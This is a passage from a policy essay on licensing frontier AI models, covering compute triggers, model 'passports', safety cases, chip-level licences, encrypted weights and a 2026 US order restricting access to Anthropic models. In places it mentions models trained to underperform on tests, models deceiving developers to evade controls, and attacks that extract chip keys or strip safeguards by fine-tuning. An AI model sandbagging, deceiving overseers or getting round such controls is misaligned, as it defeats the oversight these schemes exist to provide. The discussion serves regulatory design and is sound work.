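A law can avoid some of these errors by using each trigger for a different purpose. In the licensing scenario at the start, a model's compute total determined whether it needed tests, and the test results determined its licence. A harmless model with a high compute total would therefore be tested but face few licence conditions.

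Whether a law joins its triggers with "and" or "or" affects which models it covers. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition would have kept cheaper models out as the price of compute fell. For compulsory testing, "or" seems better, because testing a harmless model wastes some money, while missing a dangerous one could mean releasing weights that nobody can recall. A regulator might require tests if a model exceeds the compute threshold, descends from a model that did, or comes from a developer that spends more than $1 billion.

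The student model would then need to be tested at both companies. The start-up shouldn't have to repeat every test if it hasn't changed the model, but it would still have to meet conditions on how customers use it. Heavier duties could still have their own triggers. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, supports using different criteria for different policies. A duty to screen staff, for example, is better applied to large companies than to particular models.

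Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another combination, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the rules. That would cover the original company's small models and its security, but not the start-up.

All these designs would miss a small developer that trained a dangerous model from scratch with very efficient algorithms. No rule would require tests of that model, so the regulator would need the power to test any model it had reason to suspect. Those tests would probably happen after the model's release.

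### What a passport would do without a compute trigger

If legislators stopped using compute as a trigger, they would still need the passport's record of lineage and its fingerprint of the weights. If testers found a dangerous ability in one model, the lineage record would show which other models descend from it and need testing. The fingerprint would show whether the weights a company released are the ones the testers examined.

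The regulator could also use the compute entry to check test results. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scored no better than most models trained with 10^24 FLOP, the regulator could ask whether the testers had set up the test badly or the developer had held something back. A low score alone would be weak evidence of either, because efficiency varies so much between models.

Under a spending rule, the passport could help check a company's accounts. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 83 million chip-hours used for the base model would cost about $166 million. A developer that reported $50 million in total research spending would have to explain the difference.

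Passports could also improve the evidence on compute itself. For many of the largest proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of size and training data, which they describe as substantially uncertain and which passports could replace with declared figures. To keep test results comparable, each passport would also need to record how much run-time compute the testers allowed, which none of the proposed registers includes.

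## Stages and conditions of a licence

Once any trigger brings a model under the rules, the regulator has to decide what the developer may do with it and what happens if the facts change. A licence is conditional if it has four features, shown here with examples from the opening scenario: initial duties (safety tests), continuing duties (keeping the weights secure), events that reopen the licence (a major modification), and a power to change or end it (at renewal).

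A regulator would also want to act between renewals. It could suspend the licence during an investigation, revoke it, or change its terms, for example by limiting the model to fewer customers. These powers work best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models. Such an order would achieve little if people abroad had already downloaded the weights. The Center for American Progress describes American practice as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", run almost in secret and without explicit authority from Congress. Developers can hardly plan for conditions that officials decide in private, so a statute would need to set out the terms and the grounds for changing them.

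### One licence or several

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes three possible designs. A developer could obtain one licence at the outset and keep it by meeting requirements throughout training and release. Alternatively, each stage could have its own licence. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to offer the model to customers. Under the third design, a developer would need permission only to release the model, but would get it only if it had trained the model safely and securely.

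A release licence of this last kind relies most heavily on the passport, because the regulator judges the training afterwards from records. The regulator would have to tell developers in advance which records to make, since hardware evidence must be recorded during the run. Anderljung and colleagues point out two gaps that even perfect records would leave. A thief could take the weights before the developer applied for a licence, and a developer that used the model only in-house might never apply. They therefore suggest adding a development licence, which could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They consider licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, and in 2023 they thought it might be too burdensome for the models of the time.

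ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes separate licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and identify their customers. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need an application licence.

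The compute licence would apply to quite small operators. A hundred chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each would reach the limit, yet at 40 per cent utilisation they would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. A limit that low could help catch a run split among many sites, but it would probably also cover universities and ordinary businesses that will never train a frontier model.

The regulator would automatically approve an application that didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities. But someone has to test the modified model to know this, and the licence adds little if the regulator accepts the applicant's claim without checking it. A passport could help the regulator choose which claims to check by showing how much further training each applicant had done.

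ControlAI would also ban some abilities in models of any size, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a designated environment and improving other AI systems. Taken literally, the last ban would cover the hypothetical teacher model that generated training data. A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution.

The group's more recent *UK ASI Draft Bill* concentrates on prohibiting superintelligence and restricting its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the UK Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Licensing still has supporters in the UK, including speakers who called for it at a parliamentary event in September, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI,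 researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

### Who gains from a licence

A common objection is that licences protect the companies that already hold them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) makes this case, drawing on its author's experience as chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcast licences originally carried conditions meant to promote competition, fairness and diverse voices. The industry gradually got those conditions weakened or removed, and the licences came to serve their holders more than the public.

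This is useful evidence that conditions can erode, though it comes from one official's account of one agency. The comparison is less convincing on competition. Radio stations interfere with one another, so the FCC has to ration frequencies, whereas an AI regulator could license every developer that met the conditions. The cost of meeting them would still favour large companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller ones, but nobody has tried these with AI licences. Their paper had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they call it healthy to suspect bias for that reason.

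A high compute threshold would protect small companies more reliably than a subsidy, but it would also exempt any dangerous model they trained with less compute than the threshold.

### From training plan to retirement

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed staged scheme, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration, for models above 10^26 FLOP. The table combines the scheme's main stages with the entries a passport could hold, and adds a retirement stage.

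| Stage | What the passport shows the regulator | Condition that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, chips, data centre and parent models | A secure site and an agreed forecast of the model's abilities |
| During training | Compute used so far; a fingerprint of each saved version | Tests of saved versions; a pause if abilities run ahead of the forecast |
| Internal use | Which version staff are using, and which later models it helped to make | Limits on users and tasks; monitoring |
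| Limited release | Whether customers are getting the version that testers examined | Approved customers only; reports of incidents |
| General release | Full lineage and test history | Wider tests, and harder ones if the developer will publish the weights |
| Modification | Compute and data added since the last tests | Repeat tests, or a fresh application |
| Retirement | Which descendants remain in use | Secure storage or deletion of the weights; preservation of the records |

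Before training, the developer would have to forecast how well the model will perform at various points in the run, with a margin of error. If the forecast is too high, the developer pays for security it doesn't need, and if it is too low, the regulator may pause the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly. The regulator could see from the passport's running total what share of the planned compute the run had used.

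AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* has a similar step, in which developers send saved versions to outside evaluators and log them with a national regulator. Both schemes depend on testers noticing a new ability in time. Forecasts are a weaker safeguard because current methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly, as *Certified Safe* concedes.

Internal use is harder to police. *Certified Safe* grades each problem with its scheme as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". It grades secret internal use as "deep", and also showing the regulator one model and deploying another. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Regulators found out in August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them.

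An inspector with access to the weights on a developer's server could detect a substitution by comparing their hash with that of the tested version. The inspector would still need to know about every server, so the Volkswagen case is also an argument for protecting whistleblowers, who could report undisclosed ones.

### How long approval would take

A model may lose much of its value while it waits for approval, and patients or researchers who could have used it miss its benefits. *Certified Safe* rates the possible harm to American leadership in AI as a deep problem. To save time, it proposes that the regulator and developer agree on the release requirements during the months of training. The developer would then submit each test result as soon as it was ready, and the regulator would publish standard guidance for tests that many models need.

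Aviation regulators already publish guidance of this kind. Nobody knows how much time the whole arrangement would save in AI. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years. If a developer updated its model every two months, the regulator would have to consider six versions a year from that company alone, and would need a quick way to separate minor updates from important ones.

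### Aircraft certification

Most of the scheme's structure comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and it flies under restrictions. To certify the design, the FAA and the manufacturer agree a list of requirements and a plan for showing the aircraft meets each one. The manufacturer runs the tests, the FAA checks them and repeats some with its own pilots, and monitoring continues after the aircraft enters service.

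The requirements are precise; from 400 feet above the take-off surface, for example, a twin-engined aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* credits this process with the safety record of American commercial aviation. In 2024, the paper counted only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year.

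That record is the best evidence here that staged approval can work, but it also reflects decades of accident investigation and a mature understanding of flight. AI regulators have no equivalent of the 1.2 per cent rule. According to *Certified Safe*, writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them are both deep problems.

Certification can also fail when the manufacturer knows more than the regulator. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement, and it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. The count of two deaths covers American aviation, so it excludes the 737 MAX's two fatal crashes abroad.

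### The safety case

If a regulator can't write precise rules, it can ask the developer to argue that the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In industries such as nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a company to build or operate certain facilities.

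A safety case has four parts, and Buhl and colleagues sketch what each might contain for a model with a trillion parameters. The scope describes the model and its use, here by anyone with a free online account. The objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below danger levels called "red lines". The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on where to draw the red lines, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The reviewer assumes the model is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

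No developer could prove that objective from experience. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly probability p is below 10^−7, it would need n years of use without a disaster, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

This gives an n of about 30 million years. The figure therefore has to come from the argument, and the step from "the model failed these tests" to "one in ten million" is largely judgement. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that the sketch is good enough for a real model. They add that the argument from inability will stop working as models improve. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

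Safety cases have practical advantages over fixed rules. The developer, which knows most about the model, has to explain why it is safe, and can use new methods without waiting for the regulator to rewrite its rules. But reviewing a long technical argument takes time and involves subjective decisions, which outsiders may be unable to examine. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance.

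### Who would review it

How well a safety case works as a safeguard depends on the competence of the person who reviews it. Smith notes that the federal government lacks machine-learning expertise, most of which is in companies and universities. A licensing body would need its own specialists, money, computing power and the freedom to act quickly. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, which was setting up an AI safety institute, or the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience handling nuclear secrets.

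ControlAI would turn the national AI safety institutes into regulators. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute opposes this for the British safety institute, which it wants to keep as an independent technical body. Combining testing and regulation would let regulators draw directly on the testers' knowledge, but developers might share less with testers who could also punish them.

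Expert staff can still become too close to the industry. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting a wide range of interest groups, relying on independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. These precautions are sensible, but there is no record of how well they work in AI. Outside auditors could do some of the reviewing. Illinois is the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

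Auditors need methods and standards as much as regulators do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a framework OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found that most of what it needed did not yet exist, including ways to measure risk, definitions of thresholds and institutions to carry out assessments. The lack of expertise is therefore a strong objection to a full licensing system now, but a weaker one to building the system in steps, for example by requiring developers to submit safety cases for a few years before the regulator gains the power to reject them. Buhl and colleagues suggest an interim arrangement of this kind.

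### A licence that new training reopens

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical family applies to release its finished model to 200 approved companies, which will use it through the developer's servers. In its safety case, the developer claims that a customer who is allowed ten attempts at each task in a standard set of cyberattack tasks will succeed at fewer than half of them. In tests, the model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, so the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The regulator grants the licence.

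The licence requires a new safety case once further training exceeds 10 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, a condition taken from Buhl and colleagues' sketch. For this model, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must record every round of training in the passport, with the hash of the resulting weights.

| Month | New training (FLOP) | Total since the safety case (FLOP) | Consequence |
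|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 0 | Licence begins |
| May | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 (5.8%) | Developer notifies the regulator and repeats a sample of tests |
| September | 6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 (10.8%) | Developer must submit a new safety case before releasing the new version |

Neither round exceeds the limit alone, so the regulator needs the running total. The old version stays on sale in September because its weights haven't changed and the original safety case still covers them. But the new version succeeds on 15 per cent of attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success in ten attempts to 80 per cent, so the claim about cyberattacks is no longer true.

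The regulator could refuse to license the new version or vary the licence so that only companies that defend computer networks may use it. The developer might offer to limit each customer to four attempts at a task, which would lower the chance to 48 per cent. That would formally satisfy the claim, but a customer with three accounts would have twelve attempts.

The 10 per cent limit is a rough guide. Because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability with little compute, the developer in this example repeats some tests after every round. Better software or more time to answer can also improve a model without any training, which the passport would not show. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for one year of such improvements, so the licence should also expire in January, regardless of how much compute the passport records.

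*Certified Safe* sees no need for regular renewal and relies instead on repeated tests, incident reports and inspections. Those checks would catch many of the changes that a renewal would. But an expiry date forces the developer to make its case again, whereas an open-ended licence continues until the regulator finds a reason to intervene. Since the regulator is likely to be short of staff, an expiry date seems safer.

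Other events should also reopen the licence. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill, lists suitable events in its definition of a critical safety incident, including theft of or tampering with the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Most of these events would not change the passport, so the regulator would depend on prompt reports.

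### When the developer publishes the weights

If the developer later published the weights, most of these conditions would stop working, because it could no longer choose the customers, count their attempts or withdraw the model. Brookings compares people who run unlicensed models to pirate radio stations. The FCC finds those stations with vehicles that trace radio signals, but a model on a private computer gives off no such signal.

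An application licence like ControlAI's would still bind a company that builds a product openly, but not someone who modifies the model in private. Unless chips block unlicensed copies from running, the regulator has to decide before the developer publishes the model. It could require a period of limited release first. It could also test the model with the modifications that users are likely to make, though not with ones that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Safe* suggests fine-tuning a model during its safety tests if the developer plans to release it openly. It cites research in which fine-tuning removed GPT-4's protections, which is good evidence that testing only the original version would be misleading.

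Brookings would prefer a new agency that enforces standards for the effects of all AI systems, instead of licences. These standards would apply both to the company that made a model and to someone who downloaded it and used it for fraud. A regulator could enforce them alongside a licence, though it would usually act against a private user only after the harm had occurred.

### Developers abroad

A developer that dislikes a country's conditions may train its models elsewhere. The usual remedy is to attach the conditions to sales in that country, as the EU already does. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that EU safety duties generally apply to any company that deploys in the EU a model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all based in the United States, have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

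This evidence is better than the evidence for most of the other remedies, because it involves the companies a licence would cover. It shows that they will accept some duties in return for access to a large market. They might respond differently to a rule that made them wait for approval, and the Commission has been able to enforce the existing duties only since August 2026. A smaller country would have less bargaining power, since a developer could do without its customers. Even a country with a large market would have no such leverage over a foreign company that uses its model only internally.

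## Enforcing licence conditions through chips and encrypted weights

A model can keep running after a regulator revokes its licence. To prevent this, engineers have proposed building the licence's conditions into the equipment. A chip could be designed to work only with valid permission, or a developer could distribute a model's weights in encrypted form and release the key only to machines that qualify.

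### A chip that checks its own licence

A hardware licence is a small signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work. It is connected to a legal licence only if a regulator links the two, for example by having the issuer supply files only to developers that meet their legal conditions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews how such a scheme could work, following a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

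The issuer writes the chip's identity number and the permitted amount of work into a licence file and signs it with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that its owner can't alter, so it can check the signature without an internet connection. A meter on the chip counts the work. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator loads another licence.

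The signature stops operators from writing their own licences, and the identity number stops them from using one licence on many chips. To prevent reuse, each licence has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the latest one it accepted. It would have to reject an equal number too, or the newest licence would work twice. The chip must also keep the latest serial number stored when it loses power, because otherwise the operator could reset it by switching the chip off.

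Some of this technology is already in use. Many personal computers will not start if the signature on their built-in software is wrong, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. But a developer would have a much stronger reason to cheat a regulator than a customer has to cheat Intel, because the developer might gain a frontier model rather than a few extra chip functions.

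### Metering and renewal

James Petrie, one of the review's co-authors, has proposed counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. They are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify, and their count rises roughly in line with the number of operations in training. A meter could also measure energy use, arithmetic steps or data moved in and out of memory, and combining several of these measures would make tampering harder.

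Suppose a chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. A licence for 30 days of continuous use would allow 3.9 × 10^15 cycles, enough for up to 2.6 × 10^21 operations. Cycle counts, like the chip-hours on a cloud bill, give only a rough ceiling on training compute, because the actual amount depends on utilisation and number format.

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should cover. The table shows the options for the hypothetical base model, which was trained on 30,000 chips for about 116 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

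| Work per licence | Licences needed for the run | Most compute left after a refusal to renew (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day of continuous use | 3.5 million | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 510,000 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 120,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 60,000 | 9.3 × 10^25 |

If the regulator changed its mind about a licence just after renewing it for 30 days, the developer could still train a model with three times the compute of the European threshold. Daily licences would reduce that to a tenth of the threshold, but a breakdown at the issuer would then stop the whole cluster within a day.

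The developer could also save its allowance for later. The chip's licence runs out with use, not with time, so idle chips keep their unused allowance, and the developer could use it months after losing its legal licence. A calendar expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

A more serious drawback is that the meter can't detect which model the chip is running. If the issuer stops renewals because one model failed its safety tests, everything else on those chips stops as well. But the scheme is hard to evade by splitting up a training run, because each chip enforces its own limit wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to affect licences less than it affects limits on cluster size.

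### Flexible guarantees

A chip that could check the computations it runs could enforce narrower conditions. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design based on an idea by team member David Dalrymple. The design would seal each AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it. If the enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase the secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

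*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion volume, proposes keeping the enclosure and the processor separate, partly so that different parties could design and make them, which might suit governments that don't trust each other's factories.

The guarantee processor's software would contain the rules. It could halt a training run that exceeded 10^25 FLOP without a licence for that run, or require regular tests of the model and halt the run if a score was too high. The authority in charge could change the rules through software updates. A chip that missed its update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working.

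The rules can cover only what the processor can observe. If a model is searching a program for security flaws, the processor can't determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call guarding against this a very difficult open problem.

### Signed receipts for a passport

The guarantee processor could also sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording the input data, the output and the number of operations. The receipt would accompany the result to the next chip, which would add its own. A program could then follow the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up all the compute used to produce a finished model.

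For the hypothetical family, the receipts would cover the base model, the teacher's practice problems and the reinforcement learning. The teacher's work would count towards the finished model even if the developer had listed it as inference, which compute accounting can miss. The compute figure would also come from the chips, whereas the main weakness of a signed passport is that the developer supplies the figure.

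To protect trade secrets, the final receipt could show only that total compute was below some limit. That might be enough for a regulator applying a threshold, but not for a customer applying the European one-third rule or a regulator with its own counting rules. A passport should therefore keep the detailed receipts, even if most readers see only the summary.

The receipts would still miss some compute. A developer could generate the practice problems on ordinary chips and load them as training data without a receipt. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that compute could go uncounted this way and think the problem is probably solvable, but until it is solved, the total on the receipts is only a minimum for the compute used.

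Much of the system was still a research plan in April 2025. The team's remaining work included an open-source guarantee processor, accurate logging of operations, methods for checking rules on the chip, and protocols for proving how many FLOP went into a model. An earlier report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mentions a demonstration unit then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 each, which was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Both reports give an expected development time of several years, with no narrower estimate. The team is confident that some version is feasible, but expects early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

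### Weights that stay encrypted

A developer can also enforce a licence condition by encrypting the model's weights before they leave its servers, so that the customer can't use them without a key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system in which a server called a key broker releases the key only after the customer's machine has proved what it is running. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that its own administrator can't read.

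In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing systems, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this exchange. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains how it works. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The machine's processor, and if necessary its AI chip, then produces signed evidence that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running program and a temporary key for the reply. The broker checks that the signatures and the certificates behind them are valid, that no certificate has been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. It sends the decryption key only if the evidence meets the developer's conditions, and in a form that only that program can open.

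Since the challenge is new each time, a customer can't reuse evidence from a machine that once qualified. The fingerprint is the most useful part for a licence. In the earlier cyberattack example, the developer offered to limit each customer to four attempts at a task, and could write that limit into the program. A customer who removed it would change the program's fingerprint and get no key.

The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The broker can simply refuse the next request for a key, but a program that is already running has the key in its memory. Stopping it promptly would require the program to ask again at regular intervals and erase the weights if the broker refused. The fingerprint could confirm that the customer was running a version that did this.

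OPAQUE designed the standard for developers, not regulators. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says the standard "protects the model from the customer". A developer could approve a machine that a regulator would reject, so a licensing authority would need to approve the conditions or hold part of the key itself. The standard also does not restrain the developer, which still has the original weights. The flexible guarantee design could encrypt the weights before they leave the chips that trained them, so that even the developer could run them only on approved hardware.

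### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching builds are useful evidence that others can reproduce the software, but they don't show that it is secure.

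The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs both the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the logic works as written, but finding out whether a particular machine is secure requires testing that machine. Help Net Security cites no independent assessment of the hardware results, so for now they are supported only by the claims of a company with a commercial interest in them.

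A test on one H100 also leaves out the difficulty of protecting a model spread across several chips. The hypothetical base model takes up about a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 13 chips would have to share the weights and exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host processor, but that protecting several chips together would probably need extra encryption hardware on the links between them. Petrie and colleagues report that Nvidia suggested its next generation of chips would support this.

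Nvidia says its system doesn't protect against flaws in the application, attacks that interrupt the service, or weak network and storage security outside the protected area. A bug in the program that serves the model might therefore leak the weights from a machine that had passed every check.

In August 2026 OPAQUE also announced TRACE, a signed record that travels with a workload. According to OPAQUE (2026), the record shows which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. Such a record could supply the deployment entry in a passport, though the announcement doesn't cover training compute.

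### When the owner is the attacker

Hardware licences and encrypted weights both require a chip to keep secrets from its owner. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, who may never touch the machine, but an owner can keep it in a private laboratory for months. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE refers to their work without claiming to have solved the problem. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's. O'Gara and colleagues add that equipment to examine and alter chips is getting cheaper.

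A successful attack does more damage to encrypted weights than to hardware licences. If defeating a meter takes physical work on each chip, a developer would have to repeat that work on 30,000 chips to train the base model without a licence. But an attacker with the key from one approved machine could impersonate it, obtain the weights and copy them indefinitely. Encrypted weights therefore need much stronger physical protection.

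Designers can respond by making tampering difficult and detectable. If a fine mesh in the enclosure senses an opening, for example, the device might erase its keys or destroy the chip. O'Gara and colleagues recommend combining several defences that monitor one another, so an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time. However, much of the existing research concerns small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure also has to let the heat out.

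False alarms could also destroy chips and interrupt training. If each enclosure raised one false alarm a century, 30,000 enclosures would raise about 95 during the 116-day run, or nearly one a day. Destroying 95 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $2.9 million. That is small compared with the estimated $166 million for the run's computing time, but the interruptions might be harder to tolerate.

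The protection needed depends on the opponent. Seals, cameras and occasional inspections may be enough for a company that would lose its licence if inspectors caught it. They would do little against a government that didn't mind being caught, and the strong enclosures meant for that case need the most development.

For some claims, cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds. Producing proofs required about 72 times as much work per chip as ordinary inference, so proving every reply would be impractical. Proving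 one reply in 1,000, chosen after the provider had answered, would add only about 7 per cent to the work of ordinary inference. An inspector could use such proofs to check whether a provider was serving the model that testers had examined, but they can't prevent anyone from running a stolen copy elsewhere.

### Chips and weights already in circulation

Manufacturers are selling more and more chips without these features, so O'Gara and colleagues consider designs that require major changes to the chip less promising than measures that owners can add to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with seals and cameras, or with a server's network card as the guarantee processor. These could be ready sooner than a new chip but would be less secure.

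Old chips wear out or become uneconomic, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. If new designs took four years to reach the market, chips sold just before then would still be running in the seventh year. Someone planning to evade the rules could also stockpile old chips, and a country with its own factories could keep making chips without the features.

Nobody can encrypt weights that people have already downloaded. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia say that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once an organisation holds the weights. They advise companies to check the signature on a model file before testing how the model behaves. This check protects careful users from altered copies, but it won't stop someone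 who wants to remove the safeguards.

A chip might block any file whose hash is on a banned list, but light fine-tuning would change the hash. Hardware licences are more promising because they limit the chip regardless of what it runs, so they could restrict large-scale use of a public model. Small-scale use would escape these limits because many downloaded models run on gaming cards, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting to protect privacy.

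### Who controls the licences

An issuer that could stop any advanced AI chip would have great power over companies, researchers and perhaps other countries. A government could withhold renewals from its critics, or from a foreign rival, without going to court. Hackers who broke into the issuer could disrupt legitimate work on a large scale. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that officials could listen to encrypted calls. It never came into wide use because people objected to its weak security and threat to privacy.

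One reply is to limit the scheme to high-end data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. This would not affect most people's computers, but the issuer would still control the most important chips.

Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a chip should accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them, say five governments out of seven. Any three governments could then block a restriction. This would be harmless if the other four wanted an unfair rule, but if the chips needed a compulsory update to keep working, three governments could shut them all down by refusing to sign.

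The 2024 report deals with this by letting every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, perhaps just a limit on the number of connected chips, so that ordinary users could carry on. But a developer could also choose the basic rules to escape stricter ones. The limit would therefore have to be low enough to prevent a frontier training run, and distributed training makes it hard to say how low that is.

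Dalrymple's original idea offered stronger protection because the chips would have enforced agreed rules without reporting to anyone, and permanent software would have prevented anyone from later adding rules that required reports. By 2025 the team had concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this, and that authorities would need inspections and a register of chips. The team now thinks that using the chips mainly for verification, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the idea.

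Chips set up in this way would give governments trustworthy records but no way to shut the chips down, and would leave enforcement to courts and inspectors. Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course, in which an owner accepts rules that they can't remove for a fixed period. A legal licence could require that commitment from the few developers it covers, which seems easier to justify than giving one issuer power over every advanced chip. Compulsory hardware licences make more sense where courts can't reach the owner, as with chips exported to places where they may be stolen or smuggled.

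## How governments have made deployment conditional

When a model runs on its developer's servers, a government doesn't need special chips to stop people from using it. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026 by sending a letter to Anthropic. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would give officials clearer power to do the same.

### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

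Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, a copy of which was seen by Bloomberg (News Times, 2026). The order applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

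On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter did not extend the exemption to Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. This makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model, because officials can vet a few organisations but not the general public. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

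### A trigger that compute could not reveal

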